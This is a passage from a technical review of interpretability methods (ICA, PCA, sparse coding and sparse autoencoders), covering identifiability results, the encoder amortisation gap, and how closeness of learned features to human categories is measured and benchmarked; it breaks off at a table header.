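The connection also covers the log-cosh function that FastICA commonly uses. If the assumed distribution is logistic instead of Laplace, the penalty on a code u becomes 2 log cosh(u/2), a version of |u| that is smooth at zero. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski's 1995 ICA algorithm uses the logistic function in this way. They derived the algorithm by maximising the entropy of a network's outputs, and Olshausen showed that its learning rule also follows from the likelihood above.

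*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) applied this algorithm to 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the 144 ICA filters responded to edges at a particular place and angle, whereas PCA returned patterns that covered the whole patch. The outputs of the ICA filters had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for ZCA whitening.

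Olshausen and Field's sparse coding had already produced small, oriented patterns from natural images. ICA's patterns looked somewhat different at first, but they became qualitatively similar when Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on images Olshausen had preprocessed. This suggests that much of the difference came from the preprocessing.

### In what sense sparsity is a higher-order statistic

The name "higher-order" can be misleading here, because the L1 penalty depends on information that covariance lacks, even though it uses only the first power of each code and variance uses the second. A squared penalty could not choose between rotations of whitened data, but the sum of absolute values changes with the rotation, in a way that depends on the shape of the distribution.

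The table gives the average absolute value of a source with variance 1, and of an equal mixture of two such sources, also scaled to variance 1. Minimizing the L1 penalty favors whichever has the smaller average.

| Source | One source | Equal mixture of two |
|---|---|---|
| Zero 95% of the time, otherwise ±4.47 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Zero two-thirds of the time, otherwise ±1.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.80 |
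| Uniform | 0.87 | 0.82 |

For Gaussian sources, the penalty is the same for a source and a mixture, for the same reason that ICA fails on them. The penalty is clearly lower for the source that is zero two-thirds of the time than for a mixture, although a search based on kurtosis misses that source. For uniform sources, the penalty is lower for the mixture. Sparsity is therefore a narrower criterion than non-Gaussianity, since it selects for distributions with many values near zero and a few large ones.

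Sparse codes also need not be independent. Bell and Sejnowski point out that Olshausen and Field's method does not even force its codes to be uncorrelated, although making each code sparser generally reduces the dependence between them. Bell and Sejnowski's ICA method is designed to find independent components, but it doesn't guarantee independence either, because it assumes the components are heavy-tailed.

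### Three features in two dimensions

The derivation of ICA required a square dictionary, meaning one with as many elements as the data have dimensions. Olshausen notes that if Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm has more outputs than that, the extra outputs drop out.

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5, and the three add up to zero. In this example, each vector is the direction of one feature, and the features' strengths are never negative.

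ICA can return only two components, so it cannot give each of the three features its own. If one component lined up with d₁, the other would be positive for the second feature and negative for the third. If the features are independent and have the same distribution, a search based on kurtosis would not favor even that arrangement, because every projection in the plane has the same excess kurtosis, half that of a single feature.

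An SAE can have three features here. Suppose that its rows are d₁, d₂ and d₃ and that its offsets are zero. Its readings are the dot products of the activation with these directions:

| True strengths | Readings | Codes after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its code is exactly right, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU sets their codes to zero. When two are equally active, the SAE identifies the right pair but gives each a code of half its true strength. When one is more than twice as strong as the other, the weaker feature's code is zero.

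Solving the sparse coding problem for each activation does better. With nonnegative codes and λ = 0.1, the solution for two equally active features is 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The only error is shrinkage, which vanishes as λ approaches zero.

The solution is no longer a linear function of the activation. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, explain that overlapping directions can substitute for one another, so sparse coding uses only the directions needed for a given input. The coefficient on d₁ therefore depends on whether other directions could account for the same activation.

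Finding the directions is a separate problem from recovering the strengths. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Comon's conditions to a wider class of mixing models, with separate theorems for identifiability and separability. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines the mixing matrix, whose columns are the directions, apart from the order and scale of those columns. It is separable if some linear map recovers the sources, which are the strengths.

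With more sources than dimensions, separability always fails, but the mixing matrix can still be identifiable. If the three features above are rarely active together, a scatterplot of the activations shows three streaks from the origin, one along each feature's direction, so the mixing matrix is easy to read off. But no linear map can recover all three strengths. A reading vector for the first feature would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂ and d₃, so its dot product with d₁ + d₂ + d₃ would have to be 1. This is impossible because the three directions sum to the zero vector.

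### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Whether a sparse dictionary is evidence about a network's own features depends partly on whether a different dictionary could explain the same activations equally well. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which no other dictionary could.

They assume that each data point is exactly Aa, where A has m columns and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different such codes never produce the same data point. Equivalently, every set of 2k columns of A must be linearly independent, which is possible only if the data have at least 2k dimensions.

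If A meets the condition and the data are varied enough, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces every data point with at most k nonzero codes must match A, up to the order and scale of its columns. The codes must match too. This is true whichever algorithm found the dictionary.

The argument is short when k = 1, because each data point then lies along one column of A. A second dictionary that represents every point with a single column needs a column along each of those m lines. It has only m columns, so exactly one lies along each line. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer compare the subspaces spanned by different sets of k columns and show that these subspaces determine the individual columns.

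The three directions in the plane meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. If strengths could be negative, an activation containing equal amounts of the first two features would be identical to one containing a negative amount of the third. In this example, only the rule that strengths are never negative removes the ambiguity. An SAE with ReLU has this rule built in, but a network's own features may or may not follow it.

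The theorem has an advantage over Comon's because it does not assume that the sources are independent or follow any particular distribution. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) counts Hillar and Sommer's paper as one of only three papers on the noiseless case that assume nothing about the codes beyond sparsity.

The theorem requires highly varied samples rather than independent sources. If k sources are active at a time, one version requires k + 1 randomly drawn samples from every possible set of k sources. With 16 sources and 3 active at a time, that is 2,240 samples. O'Neill and colleagues' SAE has 16,896 sources with 36 active at a time, which would require about 10¹¹² samples. They trained it on 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

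These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say there is room to improve them. Far fewer samples are needed under stronger assumptions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* cites results for randomly generated codes in which roughly r log r samples are enough for a dictionary of r directions, provided at most on the order of √r directions are active at once.

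The requirement that every combination of features occur may be harder to relax for language, where some features might never occur together and others might never occur apart. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve. It therefore shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary in principle, but not that a particular SAE has learned the correct one.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that is relevant to activations, whose coordinates often have no meaning individually. Researchers randomly projected 16-by-16 image patches into a space with half as many dimensions and ran sparse coding on the projections. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but when they correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar edge patterns reappeared. The codes had kept structure that was not recognisable in the dictionary.

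### The gap between an encoder and full sparse inference

Even with the correct dictionary, an SAE can assign the wrong codes. Its encoder uses one learned function instead of solving a separate optimisation for each input, so researchers call the difference between its codes and the best sparse codes the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding and notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

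O'Neill and colleagues proved that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU, the usual design, can give the right codes for every input when the sources outnumber the dimensions and two or more are active at once. The theorem applies to cases where full sparse inference could recover the sources.

The three directions in the plane show how the proof works. Suppose a reading vector w gave the right code for the first feature whenever one or two features are active. When the first feature is active alone at strength 1, the reading w·d₁ must be 1. When the second feature is also active, the reading must still be 1, so w·d₂ = 0. The same argument gives w·d₃ = 0. The three readings therefore add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so no such w exists. Adding an offset does not help, because the code has to be right at every strength.

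The general proof extends this reasoning to all N sources. For the codes to be correct, the N readings would have to respond separately to the N sources, but a linear map cannot achieve this once the data have been reduced to fewer than N dimensions.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that the encoder must fail on some inputs, but not that it fails often or badly. O'Neill and colleagues say this result is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary can find the active features with high probability when the codes are random. The theorem also does not apply to an encoder that refines its estimate over several passes.

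The error depends on how much the directions overlap. Three directions in a plane overlap far more than typical directions in a large space, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have a dot product of only about 0.04 in magnitude. But small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If 36 features with random directions are active at equal strength, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about a fifth of that strength.

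O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 sources in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by matching each source to a learned feature and averaging the absolute correlations between the true and estimated codes. When each method learned both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than an SAE. When each method was given the true dictionary, optimising the codes separately for each input, instead of computing them with the SAE's encoder, gave the best results.

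They also tried a more realistic simulation in which some sources were active more often and more strongly than others. Scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding still scored highest, but by a smaller margin. The dictionary was therefore harder to learn with every method, and using a better encoder only partly solved this problem.

On GPT-2 Small, they compared the SAE with two alternatives that had the same dictionary size, one with an extra hidden layer in its encoder and one that performed sparse inference with 100 optimisation steps per batch. For 500 features from each method, GPT-4o wrote a description from examples, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were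 predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the sparse inference method, and 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer. So a more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily make features harder to describe, though that concern had been one argument for keeping SAE encoders simple. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because full sparse inference should have closed the gap most completely but scored no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues think they probably trained the sparse inference method poorly, and they don't explain why the extra layer helped.

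## How closeness to human categories is measured

Nobody has a list of the features a language model should contain, so researchers measure closeness to human categories indirectly. Some tests compare features with categories people have labelled in advance. In others, a person or a language model describes what the examples that activate a feature most strongly have in common. The same feature can score well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

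### Matching features to labelled categories

The most direct approach is to start with a list of human categories and see which features match them. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) describes a test of this kind that Väyrynen and Honkela devised in 2005. They measured how well features learned without labels corresponded to linguistic categories such as parts of speech, and used the results to compare ICA with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. A simple version would take words that linguists have marked as nouns or verbs, correlate those labels with each feature's values, and keep the best match for each category.

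The measured closeness depends heavily on which list of human categories is used. Musil and Mareček ran ICA on word embeddings from a corpus of news and parliamentary proceedings, and found one component for basketball scores and another for the surnames of famous people called David. People recognise both categories immediately, but both components would score poorly against a list of parts of speech. PCA might score better against that list, because the first principal component of word embeddings typically separates verbs from nouns.

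### Word intrusion

In a word intrusion test, a judge sees five words, four of which have extreme values on the feature, and tries to pick the odd one out. The test doesn't need a list of categories. Chang and colleagues used it in 2009 to study topic models, which group words that tend to occur together.

In Musil and Mareček's version for human judges, the four words are the most extreme on one component, and the intruder comes from the top 10% of words on another random component. For example, one component learned from fiction had high values for "cats", "rats", "lions" and "rabbits", and a judge would easily spot "violin" as the intruder. Musil and Mareček test both ends of every component because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.

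Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. Musil and Mareček estimate that the practical maximum accuracy is around 50%, because most components seem to be meaningful at only one end. But guessing would still find the intruder at a fifth of the meaningless ends, so the maximum should be nearer 60%.

They also used GPT-3.5 as a judge. It tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, so they asked each question five times with the words rotated and required at least three correct answers. This would lower the success rate from guessing from 20% to about 6% if the five guesses were independent, but would leave it at 20% if the model guessed the same word every time, regardless of its position.

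A feature passes this test if its top words belong together. The judge doesn't have to say what the words have in common, and the test doesn't use the rest of the vocabulary. A mixture of two sources could therefore pass if its four most extreme words all came from the same source.

### The automated interpretability score

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, but a language model's activation also depends on the preceding text, so tests on language models use whole passages. The automated interpretability score, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one language model to describe a feature and another to check the description. Cunningham and colleagues followed these steps:

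1. Record the feature's values on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest values, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask it to describe when the feature is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's value at every token of ten other fragments. Five of these have high values and five are random.
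4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and this description scored 0.55. Another description, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the feature.

A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggled to find patterns that depend on the next or previous token rather than the current one.

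Later versions often use classification, which takes less compute. In "detection", a language model reads the description and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, because a correlation of 0.5 is fairly good, while an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing when half the examples are positive.

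### Human labels and contrasting prompts

Liu and Han used human annotators, who read a component's strongest examples and, if the pattern was unclear, some with moderate, near-zero or opposite-sign values. The annotators then proposed a label and had to test it by writing new sentences that should activate the component, along with close variants that should not.

An annotator labeled one component in GPT-2 Small "after". On the sentence "The puppy ran after the ball", the component's value at "after" was −22.7, the largest in magnitude of any component. When the annotator replaced "after" with "through", the value changed to 1.5 and its rank fell to 21st. If a label fails such a test, the annotator revises it.

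Comparing a feature's values on contrasting prompts can reveal mistakes in plausible labels. Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, labelled one feature "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han measured a value of 99.5 for this feature on a sentence about a woman who was passionate about books, travel and beauty. The value fell to 77.0 when they made the subject male, and to 40.75 for a man who was passionate about cars, football and video games. All three sentences are equally positive, so the label doesn't explain these differences.

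The procedure is slow, so Liu and Han applied it to a random sample of 150 components. A second annotator then wrote new contrasting prompts for the 127 labels in which the first annotator had high confidence, and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent labels would be, because the second annotator knew the first annotator's labels. The sample contained only ICA components, so it provides no baseline from PCA or random directions.

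### Sparse probing

Sparse probing again uses categories that people have already labelled, but it allows a few features to represent a category together. Liu and Han explain the version in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, using news articles sorted by topic. To test the topic "World", SAEBench averages each feature's values over all the tokens of an article. It picks the k features whose averages differ most between World articles and other articles, trains a linear classifier on only those features, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new articles.

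With k = 1, accuracy is high only if a single feature tracks the topic. With a larger k, several features can each cover part of the topic. ICA and PCA components can be negative, so Liu and Han split each one into a positive and a negative half, and the classifier can use either.

The classifier sets its own threshold, so a feature that is often weakly active on unrelated text can still score well. Because the test picks the best features from the whole set, a method that returns more features is more likely to match a category by chance.

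### Targeted probe perturbation

A feature that helps predict one topic can also carry information about others. Targeted probe perturbation checks for this using a separate classifier for each topic. To test "World", for example, it sets the N features most associated with that topic to zero, rebuilds the activation, and runs all the classifiers again.

The score is the drop in the intended classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers. If the World classifier lost 30 percentage points of accuracy and the others lost 5 on average, the score would be 0.25. Removing features that World shares with Business would harm both classifiers and lower the score. The test measures the effect on classifiers that researchers trained, which may differ from the effect on the model's own text.

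### Why heavy-tailed features may score better

Word intrusion and the automated score both judge a feature largely by its strongest examples. This could favour heavy-tailed features, whichever method produced them.

Cunningham and colleagues' 50,000 fragments contain 3.2 million tokens. If a feature's values were independent and Gaussian, the largest would be about 5 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest in an ordinary 64-token fragment would be about 2.3 above. For the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the figures would be about 10.5 and 2.9. A Laplace feature's top examples would stand out more from ordinary text, so it should be easier to see what they have in common. A Gaussian feature could still track something people recognise, such as how formal a passage is, but a handful of top examples might not reveal it.

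Cunningham and colleagues looked for such a link among SAE features from all layers of the residual stream. The text of their appendix gives correlations with the automated score of 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.19 for skewness, while the table beside it gives 0.15 and 0.20. All of these are weak, since even the largest would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation with variance, by which PCA ranks its components, was 0.02.

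They suggest that the correlation with kurtosis explains why ICA was the best of the alternatives they compared with SAEs. The correlation may exist because heavy-tailed directions are closer to human categories, but it would also appear if heavy-tailed features were only easier for the scoring procedure to describe.

They also recalculated the scores using only random fragments in the prediction step. Every method scored lower, but SAE features still scored higher than the others, especially in early layers. High-value fragments in that step therefore can't fully explain the SAEs' lead. The check doesn't remove the possible bias, though, because GPT-4 still wrote its descriptions from the strongest examples.

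### How much context a component needs

Liu and Han propose an explanation for the link between kurtosis and interpretability. A component that responds to one word has an obvious trigger, whereas the trigger for a component that responds to the wider context may lie many words back. They call the amount of text a component needs its effective receptive field, and measure it as follows:

1. Find the example on which the component has its largest absolute value, and collect all examples with the same sign and more than half that value. There are typically about 20.
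2. For each example, run the model on the final token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11.
3. Stop when the component is again among the 15 strongest at the final token, with its original sign. If this never happens, record 11.
4. Average the recorded lengths.

Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need less context. The "after" component had an effective receptive field of 1.0 and an excess kurtosis of 298, while a component that responded to the repetition of an earlier section header had a field of 7.7 and an excess kurtosis of 23. Across the ICA components of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, the Spearman correlations between effective receptive field and excess kurtosis ranged from −0.41 to −0.50. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a few very large kurtosis values can't dominate it.

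This supports only half of the explanation, because it relates kurtosis to context but not to how easily people can label a component. Liu and Han call it a correlational diagnostic. The measure stops at 11 tokens, so it understates how much context long-range components depend on. It too uses only a component's strongest examples.

ICA may have a built-in advantage in comparisons with PCA, because only ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. If tests based on top examples favour heavy-tailed features, ICA could outscore PCA even if both came equally close to human categories, partly because its features have narrower triggers. The word "after" is a human category, but so are genre and tone, which such tests may miss.

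The size of this advantage is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues measured the link within SAE features, and Liu and Han measured theirs within ICA components, so neither result shows how much of a gap between ICA and PCA comes from kurtosis. Researchers could find out by comparing ICA and PCA features of similar kurtosis, or by drawing examples from a feature's whole range of values. Sparse probing should be less affected by this bias because it uses every labelled text, not only those on which a feature is strongest.

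### Features from networks with random weights

A feature can also match a human category without the network having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 features per dimension, with 32 active at a time. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. They compared the trained models with several random versions:

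- models in which they had replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- models in which they had done this to everything except the word embeddings
- the original Pythia models before any training

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so the same word no longer had a consistent embedding.

In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the results overlapped. The control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the automated score did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

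The linear mixing model suggests why a random network can produce such features. If x = As, then multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WA)s, which has the same sources in different directions. Most words are rare in text, so word identities can act as sparse sources, which an SAE can find after the network has mixed them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy experiments that small random networks preserve or even strengthen sparse structure.

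The scores did not capture a difference between the features of the random and trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few, even in late layers. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things.

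A feature that responds to "after" is close to a human category even in a random network. So the result does little to undermine the automated score as a measure of closeness to human categories, but it does show that a high average score is poor evidence that the network learned those categories. A method could score well just by recovering which word the network had read. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average scores do not show SAEs finding anything more in trained models, which leaves open whether they do.

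### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The partly randomised SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated classification score, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

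The restricted version with the best automated score was not very random, because training had a lot of room to improve its writing directions. Training could move each one as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, while two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

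A stricter version fixed the encoder at random values and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the automated test, so that test did distinguish a random encoder from a trained one. Sparse probing distinguished them less well. With a single feature, the random encoder scored 0.65 in one setting, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing.

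Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match a category by chance. ICA and PCA can return at most 2,304 components at that layer, so sparse probing may favour SAEs over both. It does not favour ICA over PCA in this way when both return the same number of components.

### An audit of the SAE benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, which he had helped to create. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold was 0.016 for the automated score and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowered the sparse probing threshold to 0.004.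 For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, the threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this match and the test scores. "Learnable" features are the 4,096 most frequent of the 16,384 true directions, which the SAEs had room to represent. A good test should give high correlations for learnable features and near-zero correlations for the rest.

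| Test | Fewest features used | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one learnable feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of learnable features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, learnable features (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, other features (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

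Sparse probing agreed reasonably well with the ground truth, but it did not distinguish clearly between good SAEs and better ones. With k = 16, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single learnable features, even though the average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation was unrelated to the ground truth at N = 10, and at every N it correlated better with the ground truth for features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn than for learnable ones. The automated score could not be checked this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe.

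Chanin also tracked the scores during SAE training on Gemma 2 2B. With 50 or more features removed, targeted probe perturbation scores fell for every SAE, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. He then trained four similar kinds of SAE from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four kinds. The automated score was not one of them, and four of the seven measured reconstruction rather than interpretability.

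The tests agreed more when the SAEs were very different from one another. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.44 for these SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons between ICA and PCA, which differ more than two variants of the same SAE do, but Chanin tested only SAEs.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using targeted probe perturbation to evaluate SAEs. Liu and Han, who used it to compare ICA with SAEs, respond in a footnote that they treat it as a diagnostic and interpret it together with sparse probing, human inspection and the overlap between ICA and SAE directions. This precaution is reasonable, but it gives no reason to trust the test itself. ICA outscores SAEs on the test at small and medium values of N, and Chanin found problems at both. Scores had no relation to the truth at N = 10, and they fell with training from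 N = 50 upwards.

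## Independent components against principal components in word and image embeddings

Researchers were comparing ICA with PCA on word representations by 2005. Most of these comparisons favour ICA. Some are unusually well controlled because both methods started from the same whitened data and differed only in how they rotated it.

### Word-context counts

The first comparisons used word counts instead of neural networks. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, analysed 10,000 frequent words from a collection of Project Gutenberg books containing about 22 million words. For each one, they separately counted how often each of the 1,000 most common words came immediately before it and immediately after it, which gave 2,000 counts per word. They took logarithms to stop the most frequent words from dominating, and reduced the data with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds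 the same directions as PCA on centred data. They then rotated the result with ICA. They expected ICA to find, for example, a feature shared by "must", "can" and "may", since these words occur in similar places in a sentence.

To test the features, they used 58 grammatical categories that linguists had assigned to words in the Brown corpus. The scoring method, from Väyrynen and Honkela's *Comparison of Independent Component Analysis and Singular Value Decomposition* (2005), takes two categories and two features at a time and plots every word using the features as coordinates. Words only in the first category should lie along one axis, and words only in the second should lie along the other. Words in both categories should be far from the origin, and words in neither should be at the origin. Each word adds a reward or a penalty depending on its position. For each pair of categories, the method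 keeps the score of the best pair of features, then averages these scores.

Honkela and colleagues conclude that ICA gives distinct features that reflect linguistic categories, while SVD features are hard to interpret. Musil and Mareček report that ICA was also closer to human intuition in the 2005 comparison.

The scoring method gives sparse features an advantage even if they match no category. For most pairs of categories, nearly all words belong to neither, and the penalty for such a word is its distance from the origin. For two independent Gaussian features with variance 1, this distance averages 1.25. For two independent features that are zero 95% of the time and ±4.47 otherwise, the variance is still 1, but the distance averages only 0.44. ICA could therefore beat SVD on this measure partly by returning sparser features.

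The difference between the methods also appears only when features are used individually or in pairs. Honkela and colleagues note that ICA and SVD separate the categories about equally well when all features are used together, because the total information is the same.

The features were largely grammatical because the counts covered only neighbouring words. Counting over longer passages hides most grammatical information and brings out topics. The human categories ICA can find therefore depend on what information the data contain about each word.

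### Intruder tests on word2vec

Later studies replaced counts with embeddings learned by a neural network. Static embeddings, such as those from word2vec, are learned tables and not strictly activations. The vectors inside BERT, an early transformer language model, are activations, and so are the outputs of an image model's hidden layers.

Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on news and parliamentary text and ran ICA and PCA on them. Each component has a positive and a negative end, which gave 1,024 ends to test. The table shows how often the judges picked out the intruder, a word that did not belong with the component's most extreme words.

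| Judge | ICA | Raw word2vec dimensions | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 426 (42%) | 317 (31%) | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 467 (46%) | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) |

Random guessing would find about 205 intruders, or 20%, in the human test. If people always found the intruder at meaningful ends and guessed at the others, their results imply about 276 meaningful ends for ICA and 141 for the raw dimensions. All three annotators chose the correct intruder 190 times for ICA and 90 times for the raw dimensions. They all chose the same wrong word 82 times for ICA and 120 times for the raw dimensions, so they agreed on a wrong answer more often than on the right one for the raw dimensions.

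The human test did not include PCA, so the direct comparison between ICA and PCA relies on GPT-3.5's results. The raw dimensions are a useful baseline because they are close to an arbitrary choice of axes. Word2vec's training objective uses only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so rotating both sets together would not change it. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on the PCA components than on the raw dimensions, and much better on the ICA components. People would probably rank PCA below ICA too, but this needs its own test.

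Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA scores badly because it puts as much information as possible into its first components and leaves mostly noise in the rest. If so, an average over all 512 components could hide a few good ones. In 2019, Musil found that the first component separates verbs from nouns and that later ones pick out adjectives and adverbs, modal verbs, and proper nouns. These are human categories, though broader than ICA's components for basketball scores or people called David. But the first components are not always so meaningful. In the embeddings that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied in 2023, the top few mainly tracked how common a word was.

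Most ICA components had a meaning at only one end. Musil and Mareček assigned each word to the component on which it had the largest absolute value, and called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its words were at the same end. About 360 of the 512 components were one-sided. Sources that are usually off and can only switch on in one direction would produce this pattern. GPT-3.5 found the intruder more often at ends with more assigned words, with a correlation of 0.65.

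Multiplying two components gives some evidence about words that are not at the extremes. In embeddings of fiction, one component was highest for words such as "rumble", "roar" and "murmur", and another for "cats", "predators" and "rats". The words with the highest product were "growl", "barking" and "purr", none of which was among the top 15 on either component. The components were therefore meaningful for more than the few words that an intruder test examines. But Musil and Mareček picked many of their examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often this works.

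### Comparing rotations of the same data

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four whitened versions of one set of 300-dimensional word embeddings, trained on 17 million words of English. The versions, produced by PCA whitening, ZCA whitening, varimax and ICA, differ only by a rotation. Rotation does not change dot products or distances, so any difference between the versions' scores must come from where the axes point. Comparing whitened ICA with unwhitened PCA would also have included the effect of rescaling.

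The researchers used an automatic version of the intruder test. For each axis, they took the five words with the highest values and an intruder from the lower half of that axis but the top 10% of another. The score was the average distance from the five words to the intruder, divided by the average distance among the five. A good group might be "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", with "hamster" as the intruder.

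| | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.57 |

The two methods that use higher-order information scored highest. However, no people judged the words, and a heavy-tailed axis can raise the ratio even if its top words have nothing else in common. Suppose the five top words share the same high value on one axis, the intruder is at zero on that axis, and all the words have unrelated values with variance 1 on the other 299 axes. If the shared value is 4 standard deviations, which is typical of the top of a Gaussian axis in a vocabulary of this size, the ratio is 1.01. If it is 15, the ratio is 1.17, and a ratio of 1.58 requires a shared value of about 30. Heavy tails could therefore explain part of ICA's lead, but they would have to be very extreme to explain all of it.

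The score also rose with FastICA's iteration limit, from 1.42 at 100 iterations to 1.52 at 1,000 and 1.55 at 10,000. (The last figure differs slightly from the one in the table, perhaps because the intruders are random.) The data and method stayed the same while the extra iterations brought the rotation closer to maximising non-Gaussianity, which links the score to that objective. However, the rise could reflect either better categories or heavier tails.

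Varimax's lower score is harder to explain, because varimax also looks for non-Gaussian axes. It relies on kurtosis, which is less robust than the log-cosh contrast ICA used, so a few words with very large values may have had too much influence on the rotation. The gap between varimax and ICA is larger than the gap between PCA and varimax, so the choice of higher-order measure matters a good deal.

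### Keeping only a few components per word

If each component has its own meaning, a few should be enough to describe most words. "Ferrari", for example, had large values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by keeping each word's k largest components by absolute value and setting the others to zero.

One test uses analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to …". It computes France − Paris + Rome and counts a success if "Italy" is among the ten nearest words. The table gives the average success rate over 14 types of analogy.

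| Components kept | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
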